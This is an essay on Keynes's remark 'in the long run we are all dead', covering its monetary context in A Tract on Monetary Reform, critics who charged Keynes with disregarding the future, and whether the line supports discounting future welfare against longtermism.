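# "In the long run we are all dead": what Keynes meant, and whether the line counts against longtermism

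## What was Keynes arguing when he wrote that in the long run we are all dead?

"In the long run we are all dead" is a sentence from the third chapter of *A Tract on Monetary Reform*, which the British economist John Maynard Keynes published in December 1923. He was writing specifically about what happens to prices, and how soon, when the quantity of money changes. Critics have long quoted the line as proof that he did not care about the future. More recently, people have used it to argue against longtermism, the view that looking after people who will live in the future is one of the most important moral tasks we have today.

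When Keynes (1883–1946) wrote the line in 1923, he was a fellow of King's College, Cambridge. He had represented the Treasury at the Paris peace conference of 1919, resigned, and written a best-selling attack on the treaty. He had not yet published his *General Theory* (1936), the book most people associate with Keynesian economics, and his views on the theory of money were still fairly orthodox.

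Britain had just come through a violent boom and slump. In *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), Keynes gives an index of British wholesale prices that rose from 100 in 1913 to 295 in 1920, then fell to 182 in 1921 and 159 in 1922. During the Napoleonic Wars and just after them, English prices never moved by more than 22 per cent within a single year. Falling prices do harm because a firm pays wages and buys materials now and sells the product later, for less. If firms expect prices to fall, they cut production and people lose their jobs. Keynes thought that with prices dropping 30 to 40 per cent from one year to the next, even an interest rate of 1 per cent would have been oppressive, because borrowers had to repay in money that bought far more than the money they had borrowed.

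Keynes also opposed returning to the gold standard at the prewar rate. Until the war, the Bank of England had traded gold at a fixed price of about £3 17s 10½d an ounce, which held the pound near $4.86. In 1918 an official committee under Lord Cunliffe, a former governor of the Bank, recommended going back to gold at that rate. This was still the declared policy in 1923, and it meant forcing British prices down further. Keynes wanted the Bank to aim at stable prices instead, and called the gold standard "a barbarous relic". He noted with some distaste that the Cunliffe Report described the old system as restoring balance through a "consequent slackening of employment".

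### The quantity theory of money

The line appears in a chapter that Keynes begins by defending the quantity theory of money. According to this theory, prices rise and fall in proportion to the amount of money if people's and banks' money habits stay the same. Keynes called the theory fundamental and wrote that its "correspondence with fact is not open to question".

His version starts from the observation that a banknote is useless except for what it buys. People therefore want to hold a certain amount of purchasing power, enough to cover the week's shopping or the next round of bills, and the number of pieces of paper is of no interest to them. Keynes measured this purchasing power in "consumption units", each a fixed basket of ordinary goods such as statisticians use for a cost-of-living index. Let *k* be the number of baskets that the public wants to be able to buy with the cash it holds,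 *p* the price of one basket, and *n* the number of notes in circulation. Then

*n* = *pk*

If *k* doesn't change, *n* and *p* must rise or fall together. The book's second chapter gives an example. Suppose 9 million notes are in circulation, worth $36 million in gold, or $4 each. The government prints another 3 million. If the public still wants to hold the same purchasing power, the 12 million notes are still worth $36 million in total, or $3 each. The number of notes has risen by a third, and so have prices in notes.

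Most people also keep money in the bank, and banks keep some cash in reserve against those deposits. So Keynes added two more symbols. He let *k′* stand for the number of baskets that the public wants to be able to buy with its bank deposits, and *r* for the fraction of deposits that banks hold as cash. The notes in existence must now satisfy both the public and the banks:

*n* = *p*(*k* + *rk′*)

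The result is the same as before. So long as *k*, *k′* and *r* do not change, doubling the cash doubles the price level.

Keynes held that *k* and *k′* depend partly on wealth, which changes slowly, and partly on habit. Here he quoted his old teacher Alfred Marshall, who described each person weighing the convenience of ready money against the income or enjoyment the same money would bring if spent on machinery, cattle or furniture. On this account, people choose how much money to hold, and they can choose differently when circumstances change.

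### The assumption Keynes attacked

Keynes thought the theory was indisputable up to this point. In his view, its "careless adherents" went wrong by also assuming that a change in the quantity of money cannot itself affect *k*, *k′* or *r*. In mathematical terms, they treated *n* as an independent variable. If that were right, anyone who knew how much money the authorities were going to create or withdraw could calculate the change in prices.

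Keynes allowed that "in the long run" this is probably true, and he gave an example. Suppose that after the American Civil War the law had fixed the dollar at 10 per cent below its actual 1923 value. Keynes thought that by 1923, almost sixty years after the war, there would have been exactly 10 per cent more cash and prices would have been exactly 10 per cent higher, with people's money habits unaffected. Every wage, debt and price would by then have adjusted to the smaller dollar. This is long-run equilibrium, the state an economy should settle into once it has fully adjusted to a change.

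Keynes objected that "this *long run*" misleads anyone who has to deal with events as they happen. The famous sentence comes next: "*In the long run* we are all dead" (his italics). Economists, he added, "set themselves too easy, too useless a task" if in "tempestuous seasons" they can tell us only that "when the storm is long past the ocean is flat again". Slate's *What Keynes Meant When He Said, "In the Long Run We Are All Dead"* (2013) sensibly extends the metaphor to a ship. Reaching the right port matters a great deal, but in the middle of a storm the crew needs advice about the storm.

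Keynes made most of his argument in the less famous paragraphs after the quip, where he gave reasons why habits do react to a change in the quantity of money. Between 1900 and 1914, central banks kept gold largely for show and tended to lock away any new gold they received. This raised their reserve proportion *r*, so the growing output of the South African mines raised prices less than it would have if *r* had stayed the same. Similarly, when the early stages of an inflation brought peasants more money for their crops, they felt richer and hoarded a larger share of it, which raised *k*. In both cases, a moderate increase in money raises prices less than proportionately.

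A large increase can do the opposite. Once people expect prices to keep rising, they try to get rid of money, *k* falls, and prices rise faster than the stock of notes. Keynes had described this in the previous chapter. In Moscow, at the worst point, a grocer who sold a pound of cheese would run to the central market to buy more before the roubles lost their value. In Germany the number of paper marks rose about 200-fold between December 1920 and June 1923, while each mark's value in gold fell about 2,500-fold, roughly twelve times the fall that a forecaster who assumed fixed habits would have predicted.

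Although Keynes granted the long-run claim, he did not think it was certain. He wrote that the disproportion between money and prices might be permanent, since habits, once changed, "will not revert to exactly their old shape". But his main complaint would stand even if the claim were entirely true.

### Britain from October 1920 to October 1922

Keynes put British figures into his equation to show the size of the effect, using one month near the end of the boom and one near the bottom of the slump. He warned that the figures were rough. "Cash" here means notes in circulation plus private deposits at the Bank of England.

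| | October 1920 | October 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Price level, *p* (October 1922 = 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cash, *n* (£ million) | 585 | 504 |
| Bank deposits (£ million) | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Fraction of deposits that banks held in cash, *r* | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Public's cash at October 1922 prices, *k* (£ million) | 230 | 300 |
| Public's deposits at October 1922 prices, *k′* (£ million) | 1,333 | 1,700 |

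The last two rows follow from the others. In October 1920 the banks held 12 per cent of £2,000 million, or £240 million, in cash. That left £345 million with the public. Prices were one and a half times what they would be two years later, so this £345 million bought only as much as £230 million would buy in October 1922. Dividing the deposits by 1.5 in the same way gives 1,333. The equation for the two dates is then:

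October 1920: 585 = 1.5 × (230 + 0.12 × 1,333)

October 1922: 504 = 1 × (300 + 0.12 × 1,700)

Cash fell by 14 per cent. If people's habits had not changed, prices would also have fallen by 14 per cent, taking the index from 150 to about 129, but it fell to 100. Roughly 21 points of that 50-point fall match the reduction in cash. The other 29 match the public's decision to hold more of its purchasing power as money, with 30 per cent more in cash and nearly 28 per cent more in the bank. Keynes calculated that if people returned to their habits of 1920, prices would rise by 30 per cent without any extra notes.

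Keynes worked out *k* and *k′* from the equation, so the equation was bound to fit, and two dates cannot show why people were holding more money. He himself thought that *k* and *k′* tend to fall in booms and rise in depressions whatever happens to *n* and *r*. The figures do show that habits can shift enough in two years to ruin a forecast based on the quantity of cash alone. The peasants, the central banks and the German inflation are better evidence that a change in the quantity of money causes the shift.

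Keynes's policy conclusion needs only the first point. If habits swing, keeping the amount of money steady will not keep prices steady, and Keynes criticised "old-fashioned advocates of sound money" for supposing that it would. He thought the authorities could control *n* and *r*, or ought to be able to. They should use the bank rate, the Bank of England's lending rate, to moderate swings in *k* and *k′*, and where that was not enough they should vary *n* and *r* deliberately to offset them. On his figures, keeping prices in October 1922 at their October 1920 level would have required £756 million of cash, but there was only £504 million. The £756 million overstates the need, because people would have had less reason to build up their balances if they had not expected prices to fall. The British authorities had instead cut the supply of cash while the public was trying to hold more, which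 Keynes thought had "materially aggravated the severity of the late depression".

The algebra bears on the dispute over gold because, under an unregulated gold standard, the quantity of cash depends on the world's supply of gold and demand for it, so the central bank can't adjust it as Keynes wanted. Bibow (2020), in *The General Theory as "Depression Economics"?*, summarizes the advice of the *Tract* as putting internal stability ahead of any external commitment such as gold. Britain instead returned to gold at the pre-war rate in 1925 and, as Bibow recounts, stagnated for the rest of the decade while the world economy was lively.

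### Two readings of the passage

In Equitable Growth's *A note on Niall Ferguson*, the economist Brad DeLong reads the passage as a purely technical point about how to use the quantity theory. On his reading, Keynes was arguing that nobody can work out the effect of a change in the money supply without asking whether *k*, *k′* and *r* will change as well. Economists now call this principle the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. It holds that a forecast of a policy's effects has to allow for how people change their behaviour in response. DeLong wonders why they don't call it the Keynes critique. He thinks the line about death is there to wake up a reader whose attention may be flagging, and that it has nothing to do with attitudes to the future or discount rates.

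The surrounding sentences support DeLong's main point, and so does Keynes's later practice. Carabelli and Cedrini, in *This Time Is… Complex. Keynes on Time*, find that Keynes did much the same thing in the *General Theory* when he exposed the classical economists' unspoken assumptions that one variable was independent of another. But DeLong explains the word "useless" by saying that the simple theory generates wrong predictions, which does not quite fit the metaphor, because the ocean does go flat as predicted. The prediction is useless because the calm comes too late and the storm that worries the sailors is left out.

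The political theorist Stefan Eich takes up that second complaint in *Are we all dead in the long run?*. He stresses the words "this long run" and takes the italics in the next sentence as a sign that Keynes was using other people's phrase. Keynes's target, he argues, was the particular long run of the economists of his day, and Eich finds three complaints against it. It has no date, so nobody can say whether it will arrive in twelve months or seven years. It treats equilibrium as the natural state of an economy. And it leaves out the costs of getting there and who bears them. Eich (2024) concludes in *Expedience and experimentation* that Keynes rejected only this version of the long run.

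Eich is right about the scope of the remark, and the *Tract* contains evidence that he does not mention. Keynes used the phrase "in the long run" elsewhere in the book in his own voice, without italics or quotation marks. At the end of the second chapter, a few pages before the quip, he asked readers to look past the daily ups and downs of the French franc. He argued that its level would be determined "in the long run" by how much of their earnings French taxpayers would give up to pay the holders of government debt. He can hardly have thought all long-run reasoning worthless.

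The three complaints have uneven support. The complaint about the missing date is a fair inference from a passage whose only example covers almost sixty years, though Keynes did not state it explicitly. The complaint about natural equilibrium has less support in this chapter. Keynes had learned from Marshall that market economies reach a natural equilibrium at full employment, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) recounts, and here he still wrote comfortably of an economy passing from one equilibrium to another. He did reject, in the first chapter, leaving the value of money to chance as if it were the weather. His doubts about equilibrium itself came later, as Eich acknowledges.

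The book does, however, contain many examples of the harm done during economic transitions. In the fourth chapter, Keynes described how Czechoslovakia had used foreign loans to raise its currency to nearly three times the previous year's low. The policy brought an industrial crisis and serious unemployment, and the crown was still worth less than a sixth of its pre-war value. Keynes wrote that he did not know what the purpose had been. Eich traces Keynes's concern with the harm of transition to an essay on Edmund Burke that he had written in 1904.

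So DeLong better explains what the paragraph argues, and Eich better explains why Keynes thought the argument mattered. The "we" who will be dead are the people asking for advice during the slump, such as a merchant whose stock is losing value or a worker whose employer has stopped taking orders. An economist who tells them where prices will settle may be telling the truth, but has given them nothing to act on. In the chapter, Keynes never weighed their welfare against that of people born later.

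## Did Keynes disregard the future, as Hazlitt and others charged?

People were soon quoting the line without the rest of its chapter. The American journalist Henry Hazlitt (1946), in *Economics in One Lesson*, treated it as the motto of a school of economists. His book, published the year Keynes died, taught that economists should trace a policy's longer effects as well as its immediate ones, for every group and not just one. Hazlitt blamed nine-tenths of the harmful economic fallacies of his day on neglect of this rule.

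Hazlitt complained in his opening chapter of supposedly brilliant economists who "deprecate saving and recommend squandering on a national scale". When anyone asks where this will lead, he wrote, they reply that in the long run we are all dead, as a prodigal son might answer his father. He called such replies "shallow wisecracks" and warned that "today is already the tomorrow which the bad economist yesterday urged us to ignore". Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2016) reprints a similar objection from a 1993 book by Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway, who wrote that long runs do come, and large numbers of people are still alive to deal with them.

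This is a good answer to anyone who uses the line to dismiss consequences. Keynes did not use it that way in 1923, when he was arguing for stable prices, and Hazlitt did not quite claim that he did. In his preface, Hazlitt explains that he left Keynes's name out on purpose. He thought fallacies become anonymous once they are popular, and he wanted to attack the version that governments acted on rather than sort through each author's caveats.

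### The spendthrift and the saver

Hazlitt's main case against the "squanderers" is a story about two brothers, which he took from the nineteenth-century French writer Frédéric Bastiat. Each brother has an inheritance that yields $50,000 a year. Alvin spends all of it, and some of his capital, on nightclubs, servants and a racing stable. Waiters and jewellers adore him, and the jobs he supports are easy to see. Benjamin spends $25,000, gives $5,000 to charity, and banks or invests the other $20,000. The jobs he supports are harder to see, because his bank lends the money to businesses, which buy machines, ships and buildings that workers have to make. Hazlitt concluded that a dollar saved gives as much employment as a dollar squandered. Twelve years later Alvin is broke and writing begging letters to Benjamin, whose investments have raised both his own income and the nation's output.

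Hazlitt then gave an example for a whole country. In the first year it produces 100 units, consumes 80 and puts 20 into capital goods. He assumed that this investment raises output by 2.5 units every year. By the eleventh year the country produces 125 units and consumes 100, as much as its entire output at the start. He offered these figures in reply to people who mocked the nineteenth century for baking an ever larger cake and never eating it. He didn't name them, but Keynes had used the same image in 1919.

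The argument depends on Benjamin's savings turning promptly into somebody else's spending. Hazlitt trusted the interest rate to bring this about. As the price of borrowed capital, it would fall when savings were plentiful until businesses wanted to borrow them. Keynes came to deny that this reliably happens. As the economist John Lunn summarizes Keynes's later view in *Let Us Eat and Drink, for Tomorrow We Die* (2017), investment depends more on the "animal spirits" of businesspeople than on the interest rate, so if everyone tries to save more, spending and then incomes fall, and the community may save no more than before. Keynes added that thrift would be a virtue if the interest rate did adjust to keep people in work.

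Hazlitt knew that money sometimes sits idle. He wrote that once a downturn has begun, people put off buying because they fear for their jobs or expect lower prices, and that this can "intensify and prolong" the depression. He denied only that putting off buying starts a depression. His eleven-year calculation explicitly leaves out booms and slumps, although a slump is exactly when Keynes wanted more spending. The cash and deposits that the British public built up between 1920 and 1922 look very much like the idle balances Hazlitt described.

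So in an ordinary year Benjamin's $20,000 may do everything Hazlitt promised, but in a bad year it may employ hardly anyone. Two people who cared equally about the America of 1990 could have taken opposite sides in 1946 because they disagreed about how often bad years come, or whether public spending helps in them. EconoSpeak's *How Long Before You Have to Order a Refill* (2016) suggests that the quarrel became so heated because Keynes's economics no longer treated saving as a virtue in itself, and many conservatives prized that virtue. It also points out that the spending Keynes wanted to promote included investment.

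Hazlitt largely agreed with what Keynes had said in 1923. In his opening chapter he warned that looking only at a policy's long-run results is also a mistake, one "often made by the classical economists", which led to "a certain callousness" toward people who were hurt immediately. In his last chapter he wanted society to treat workers displaced by new machines with sympathy, and to see whether some of the gains from progress could help them find other work. He thought neglecting the long run was far more serious, because comparatively few people still made the opposite mistake. He said those few were mainly professional economists, but they were the people Keynes had been addressing.

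### From Hayek to Ferguson

Friedrich Hayek turned the line against Keynes before Hazlitt did. In *The Pure Theory of Capital* (1941), he attacked monetary policies that aim for the greatest immediate effect. He argued that the slower effects of today's policy set the conditions for later policy and leave less room to choose. He called the growing concentration on short-run effects "a betrayal of the main duty of the economist". He complained that people were even being told that, since "in the long run we are all dead", short-run considerations alone should guide policy, and he compared this view to *après nous le déluge*, "after us, the flood".

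Keynes had said nothing of the kind in the *Tract*. DeLong accuses Hayek of knowingly inventing a false context. The context is certainly false, but the passage can't prove that Hayek knew it was. Hayek is more moderate in the surrounding pages, where he accepted that monetary policy can do a great deal in the very short run, that a modern credit system probably needs some deliberate control of money, and that economists' attention to the forces behind money "may sometimes have gone too far". Ludwig von Mises, who used the same French phrase in *Human Action*, also made an exception for emergencies. He wrote that it may sometimes make sense for a man to heat his stove with his furniture, provided he doesn't imagine that he has discovered a new fuel.

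Later critics were more interested in Keynes's character. The economist Joseph Schumpeter (1946), in *John Maynard Keynes*, an obituary for the *American Economic Review*, called him childless and his philosophy of life "essentially a short-run philosophy". As DeLong points out, Schumpeter didn't cite the line about the long run. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb did, and saw an "obvious connection" between it and Keynes's homosexuality. She traced his economics to the Bloomsbury group, his London circle of writers and artists, which she thought prized immediate satisfactions. The management writer Peter Drucker (1983), in *Schumpeter and Keynes*, called the line fatuous and thought it irresponsible to ignore the effects of today's measures long after "we are all dead".

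Asked about the line at an investors' conference in May 2013, the historian Niall Ferguson suggested that Keynes cared little for future generations because he was gay and had no children. As Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky recounts in *Niall Ferguson was wrong about Keynes* (2013), Ferguson soon issued an "unqualified apology" and called his words "as stupid as they were insensitive". In an open letter, Ferguson added that people without children obviously care about future generations too, and that he had forgotten that Keynes's wife, Lydia Lopokova, had miscarried. The biographical argument therefore fails, and it would have been irrelevant to deflation and public spending even if its facts had been right.

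According to EconoSpeak, economists divided up their subject after the theoretical battles of the 1970s. Keynesians got the short run, when prices are slow to adjust, and their rivals got the long run. Many people then assumed that Keynes himself had drawn the line there, which is probably part of why the charge has lasted.

### The argument from Keynes's ethics

Lunn's article makes the most careful case against Keynes. He thinks Keynes's emphasis on the short run began well before the Great Depression, in the philosophy Keynes developed at Cambridge between 1903 and 1906 under G. E. Moore's influence. Moore held that only states of mind are valuable in themselves, and that the best are the pleasures of friendship and the enjoyment of beautiful things. On Lunn's account, Keynes came to prefer present experience to the Victorian duty to save and build, and he still embraced Moore's philosophy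 in a 1938 talk. Lunn contrasts Keynes with his friend Dennis Robertson, an economist who accepted industrial disruption for the sake of greater wealth later.

Sympathetic writers have said similar things. An essay in The Spectator (1976) traced Keynes's economic originality to his circle's "overwhelming sense that life was to be lived for the present". In his three-volume biography, *John Maynard Keynes*, Skidelsky wrote that Keynes "gave priority to immediate goals" in his moral thinking. He also wrote there, more bluntly, that the famous remark sums up Keynes's "indifference to the long run" (quoted by Eich).

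But Moore's theory does not imply indifference to the future. It concerns what is worth having, and someone who thinks that friendship and beauty are the best things in life can want people in 2030 to have them too. Lunn relies on Skidelsky's comparison of the quip to a line in which Goethe asks the passing moment to stay, but he gives no passage in which Keynes himself connects his economics with Moore in this way. Lunn also quotes a sentence from the *Tract* that does not fit his case. In it, Keynes lists among the evils of a depreciating currency that it lets a community "live on its capital unawares". Keynes therefore warned against Alvin's way of life in the same book as the quip.

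The second half of Lunn's case, about what happened after Keynes, draws on James Buchanan and Richard Wagner, who argued in 1977 that borrowing makes public services look cheaper than they are, so voters ask for more of them. Textbooks told governments to run deficits in slumps and repay the debt in booms, but in Lunn's view governments never seem to repay it. He points to American federal debt, which by the time he wrote had reached its highest level relative to national income since the Second World War. This is a serious worry about Keynesian policy in a democracy, and it counts against Keynes's assumption that politicians would be competent and public-spirited. But it has little bearing on whether he cared about the people who would inherit the debt.

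Lunn finds the full passage "more nuanced" than the quip, which he thinks makes sense in context. He says only that Keynes "may have intended" to imply that the long run doesn't matter. He also doubts there is any clear theoretical link between stabilizing an economy and slowing its long-run growth.

### What Keynes wrote about later generations

Himmelfarb's evidence that Keynes ridiculed saving came from *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), Keynes's attack on the Versailles treaty. In it, he described pre-war capitalism as a "double bluff" in which workers accepted a small slice of the cake they helped to bake, and capitalists took the best part on the unspoken condition that they ate very little of it. Saving became "nine-tenths of virtue", and neither the savers nor their children were ever to eat the cake.

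Himmelfarb ended her quotation there. In the next sentence, Keynes says that by writing this he does "not necessarily disparage the practices of that generation." He argued that the cake had been too small to make anyone much better off if everyone had shared it. Society was working for "the future security and improvement of the race", and if people left the cake to grow, there might one day be enough to free posterity from overwork and hunger. Keynes worried that population might grow faster than the cake, or that a war might consume it early.

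DeLong is right that the cut reverses the general meaning of the passage, but he goes too far when he says that Keynes was praising the old habit of saving. Keynes's phrase "not necessarily disparage", which appears in the sentence just before DeLong's quotation begins, is weaker than praise. Keynes thought that this saving had been vital to progress, but also that it rested on a deception that the war had exposed.

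He returned to the subject in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay written during a world depression to "take wings into the future". He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, or growth of about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. If there were no major wars and no great increase in population, humanity might by then have solved its economic problem, or be close to it. People might work fifteen hours a week, and their difficulty would be learning to live well. Eich describes the essay as speculation meant to stretch the imagination rather than prediction. That is partly right, but Keynes did write "I would predict", and he calculated his figures from compound growth.

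In the same essay he called the unemployment caused by new machinery a "temporary phase of maladjustment", and wrote that "in the long run" mankind was solving its economic problem. That sounds like the economists he had criticized in 1923, but Keynes told his readers he was setting the present aside. He didn't offer his predictions for 2030 as a remedy for the slump.

The essay also contains the strongest evidence for the charge. Keynes mocked the "purposive" man, who cares more about the remote results of his actions than about their quality or their immediate effects. Such a man "does not love his cat, but his cat's kittens", and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on for ever. He keeps putting off enjoyment. Keynes illustrated this with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*, in which a tailor comes to collect £2,000. The Professor offers him £4,000 if he will wait another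 year, as he evidently does every year, and the tailor happily agrees and leaves without his money. Keynes looked forward to a time when people would again admire those who "take least thought for the morrow".

But Keynes warned that "the time for all this is not yet." For at least another hundred years, people would have to go on honouring "avarice and usury and precaution", because only these could lead them out of poverty. Even after that, it would "remain reasonable to be economically purposive for others". Lunn quotes the essay at length but leaves out this important sentence. Keynes objected to people who postpone enjoyment for ever, because under their rule the grandchildren would get no jam either, but he had no objection to making jam for them.

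Keynes also looked far ahead in his wartime writing on reconstruction. "In the long run almost anything is possible," he wrote in a 1942 article for *The Listener*, the BBC's journal, which Eich sets beside the older line. Keynes told readers not to fear "large and bold schemes", and wanted plans that were "big, significant, but not hasty". Ecological Headstand's *The Long-Term Problem of Full Employment* reproduces a paper in which he proposed that public or semi-public bodies should carry out or influence two-thirds to three-quarters of all investment, under a stable long-term programme, to keep booms and slumps within narrower limits. The proposal shows that he was planning beyond the short term, though a critic may dislike so large a role for the state.

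The two remarks about the long run are consistent. A country with twenty years to rebuild can do things it could never do by next winter, and a worker who has lost his job needs help before then.

Keynes did not disregard the future, and Skidelsky's word "indifference" is too strong. Skidelsky gave a better account in 2013, when he wrote that Keynes discounted the future because of uncertainty, and so was reluctant to impose certain pain now for a doubtful gain later. Skidelsky finds Keynes's view too sweeping, since we do know something from experience about where bad behaviour leads. The evidence in Keynes's favour deals mostly with living standards and stops after about a century, so it doesn't show how he would have weighed the interests of people living thousands of years from now.

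## Does the line give a reason to count future people for less?

Keynes's most distant forecast looked a hundred years ahead, while longtermists think about thousands or millions of years. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) defends strong longtermism, the claim that in many situations the long-run effects of our actions matter more than anything else about them.

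One argument for longtermism starts with an estimate of how many people will live in the future. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, more than 10,000 for every person alive today. The argument also relies on the moral premise that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs, and on the claim that some present acts predictably affect the far future, above all those that make human extinction less likely.

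The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022), quotes Keynes against this way of thinking. He discusses the inventor Danny Hillis, who was working on a cancer-research company and a clock meant to run for 10,000 years inside a Texas mountain, and who said in 2011 that the clock was more important. Karpf answers that cancer is a present problem, and that in the long run we are all dead. He fears that concern with extinction gives rich people an excuse to neglect poverty, racism and climate change. He still wants to guard against existential risks and leave a better world to our children, but he asks for "a discount rate to the future — one that increases over time".

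A longtermist could easily agree with Karpf about the clock, since it is hard to say whom it will help. Giving present and future people equal weight also protects cancer patients, because a life saved in 2030 counts for as much as one saved in 2530. Present causes lose in the longtermist calculation only when the alternative would help far more people. So Karpf needs a reason to count those people for less, and Keynes's line could supply one in several ways.

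### "We" will not be there

Everyone now alive will be dead in the long run, but humanity may not be. To conclude that the long run doesn't matter, one must also assume that only present people count, which hardly anybody believes. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that a hiker drops a glass bottle and leaves the pieces, and a child cuts herself on them a century later. Most people would say that the hiker should have picked up the glass, even though the child had not been born when the bottle broke.

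A more defensible premise is that we have reason to make people's lives good, but no reason to create more people with good lives. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. Under this view, the hiker can still have a reason to clean up for the child on the path, who will be born either way. But the view also implies that extinction is bad mainly for the people who die in it, and that people who never exist lose nothing, so anyone who accepts it can dismiss most of the 100 trillion.

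Greaves and colleagues reply that such a person should still be a longtermist, because present choices also affect how well later people live. A warmer climate, for instance, could slow economic growth indefinitely. But as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984, large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so people living in 2300 could not say that a different climate policy would have made *them* better off. The reply works only if we may compare the welfare of whoever would exist under each policy. The person-affecting view is a serious objection to part of longtermism, but Keynes's line doesn't support it, because the line doesn't address whether it is good to create happy people.

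### Later welfare counts for less

Economists routinely count future benefits for less than present ones, and they have two quite different reasons for doing so. The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, separates them:

discount rate = pure time preference + (growth rate × how fast extra income loses value)

The growth term reflects the fact that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists write σ for how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If σ is 1, doubling people's income halves the good that another pound does them. If σ is 1.5, it cuts that good by nearly two-thirds. Pure time preference, the discount that remains when incomes do not change, counts a person's welfare for less only because it comes later.

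The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives the values that the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern used in their work on climate change. The discount rates below are based on assumed income growth of 2 per cent a year.

| | Pure time preference | σ | Discount rate | Value today of £1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
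| Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 3% | £52 |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 5% | £8 |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | £125 |

Cline has no pure time preference, yet he values the future £1,000 at only £52 because he expects the people who receive it to be rich. Keynes could have argued the same way. If people in 2030 were going to be four to eight times as rich as people in 1930, as he predicted, then a pound would do four to eight times as much good in 1930 as in 2030 (taking σ as 1). That is a reason to spend on the unemployed of 1930 without counting people in 2030 for less. If later people were going to be poorer, it would become a reason to spend on them instead.

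Pure time preference is the part of discounting that counts people themselves for less, and even a low rate has very large effects over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for about as much as a third of one person's welfare today. Greaves and colleagues consider a choice between sparing one person torture a decade from now and sparing two people torture a century from now, with no other consequences. At 1 per cent, the one person counts for 0.91 of a person today and the two together for 0.74, which implies that you should spare the one. That is very hard to believe.

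Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". He asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed there is a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and that saving brings it nearer. He concluded that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment.

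Keynes, who edited the journal that published the paper, gave Ramsey a short proof of this rule. Suppose the nation saves £*z* a year. If it saves £1 less, it needs an extra 1/*z* of a year to reach the same point, so everything that follows, including Bliss, comes 1/*z* of a year later. The nation therefore spends that fraction of a year at its present level of enjoyment instead of at Bliss. At the best rate of saving, the enjoyment lost through this delay exactly equals the pleasure of spending the pound.

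As Ramsey noted, the proof works only if later enjoyment counts in full. So five years after the *Tract*, Keynes was contributing to a theory that gave every generation equal weight. When Ramsey died in 1930, Keynes called the paper one of the most remarkable contributions ever made to mathematical economics. This does not prove that Keynes shared its moral premise, since the condemnation of discounting is Ramsey's alone and one can help a friend with a proof without accepting its assumptions.

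Ramsey had not always talked that way. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes a talk he gave in 1925 to the Apostles, a private Cambridge discussion society. Ramsey said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". He may have changed his mind by 1928, or presented a more respectable view for publication. Dasgupta prefers an explanation he heard from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was describing his own feelings in the talk and asking what a society should do in the paper. If so, a person can feel about the far future as Ramsey did in 1925 and still think that feeling is a bad basis for policy.

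### The case for some time preference

The best argument for discounting future welfare is that giving it equal weight seems to demand too much of people living now. Investment usually returns more than it costs, so each generation can do more good by giving up consumption for the next, which is then in the same position. In Ramsey's example, a family with £500 a year would save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that, in a very simple economy where investment always earns 5 per cent, Stern's values would imply that the nation should save 98 per cent of its output, however poor it is. The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded that nobody should settle on a zero discount rate before seeing what it requires.

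But a higher σ can also reduce the sacrifice. In the same simple economy with no time preference, the best saving rate is 1 divided by σ, which is 67 per cent with Cline's σ of 1.5 but 25 per cent if σ is 4. A higher σ gives more weight to the needs of poorer people, and in a growing economy those are the earlier generations. They keep more of their income because they need it more, not because they live earlier.

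Koopmans and Peter Diamond found a more technical problem. Suppose the future is infinite, and we want a numerical measure that ranks every possible sequence of generations. The measure must rise whenever one generation gains and none loses, and it must never jump because of a tiny change in welfare. Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, that no such measure can treat all generations equally. This is a real difficulty for anyone adding up welfare over an endless future, but it disappears if the future is finite, even one a billion years long. The proof also gives no reason to prefer a discount rate of 1 per cent a year to one of one-thousandth of 1 per cent.

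People may also be entitled to favour those close to them. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* describes moral theories that let us give some priority to our "nearest and dearest", for example by buying a present for our child when a charity could do more good with the money. This may well justify caring more about our grandchildren than about people in 2800. But it does not make a stranger in 2800 matter less than a stranger in 2200, since we are close to neither.

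### Should the rate rise or fall?

Karpf argues for discounting mainly by analogy with the past. We mourn the victims of a recent tragedy more than the victims of the Black Death, so he thinks we owe more to people living 50 years from now than to those living 750 years from now. But we cannot help the victims of the Black Death, which is reason enough to leave them out of our plans. Karpf also says that the dead have no moral standing and the living have full moral standing. By that rule, people alive in 750 years will have full standing when our choices affect them.

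His comment on the broken bottle is better. If the glass lies there for a century, many other people could have cleaned it up, and the responsibility gradually passes "from me to us". This is true of litter and many other public problems. Other people's chances to clean up lower the first hiker's share of the blame, and perhaps the chance that anyone gets hurt, but they don't make the cut less painful. The point does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to repair the damage.

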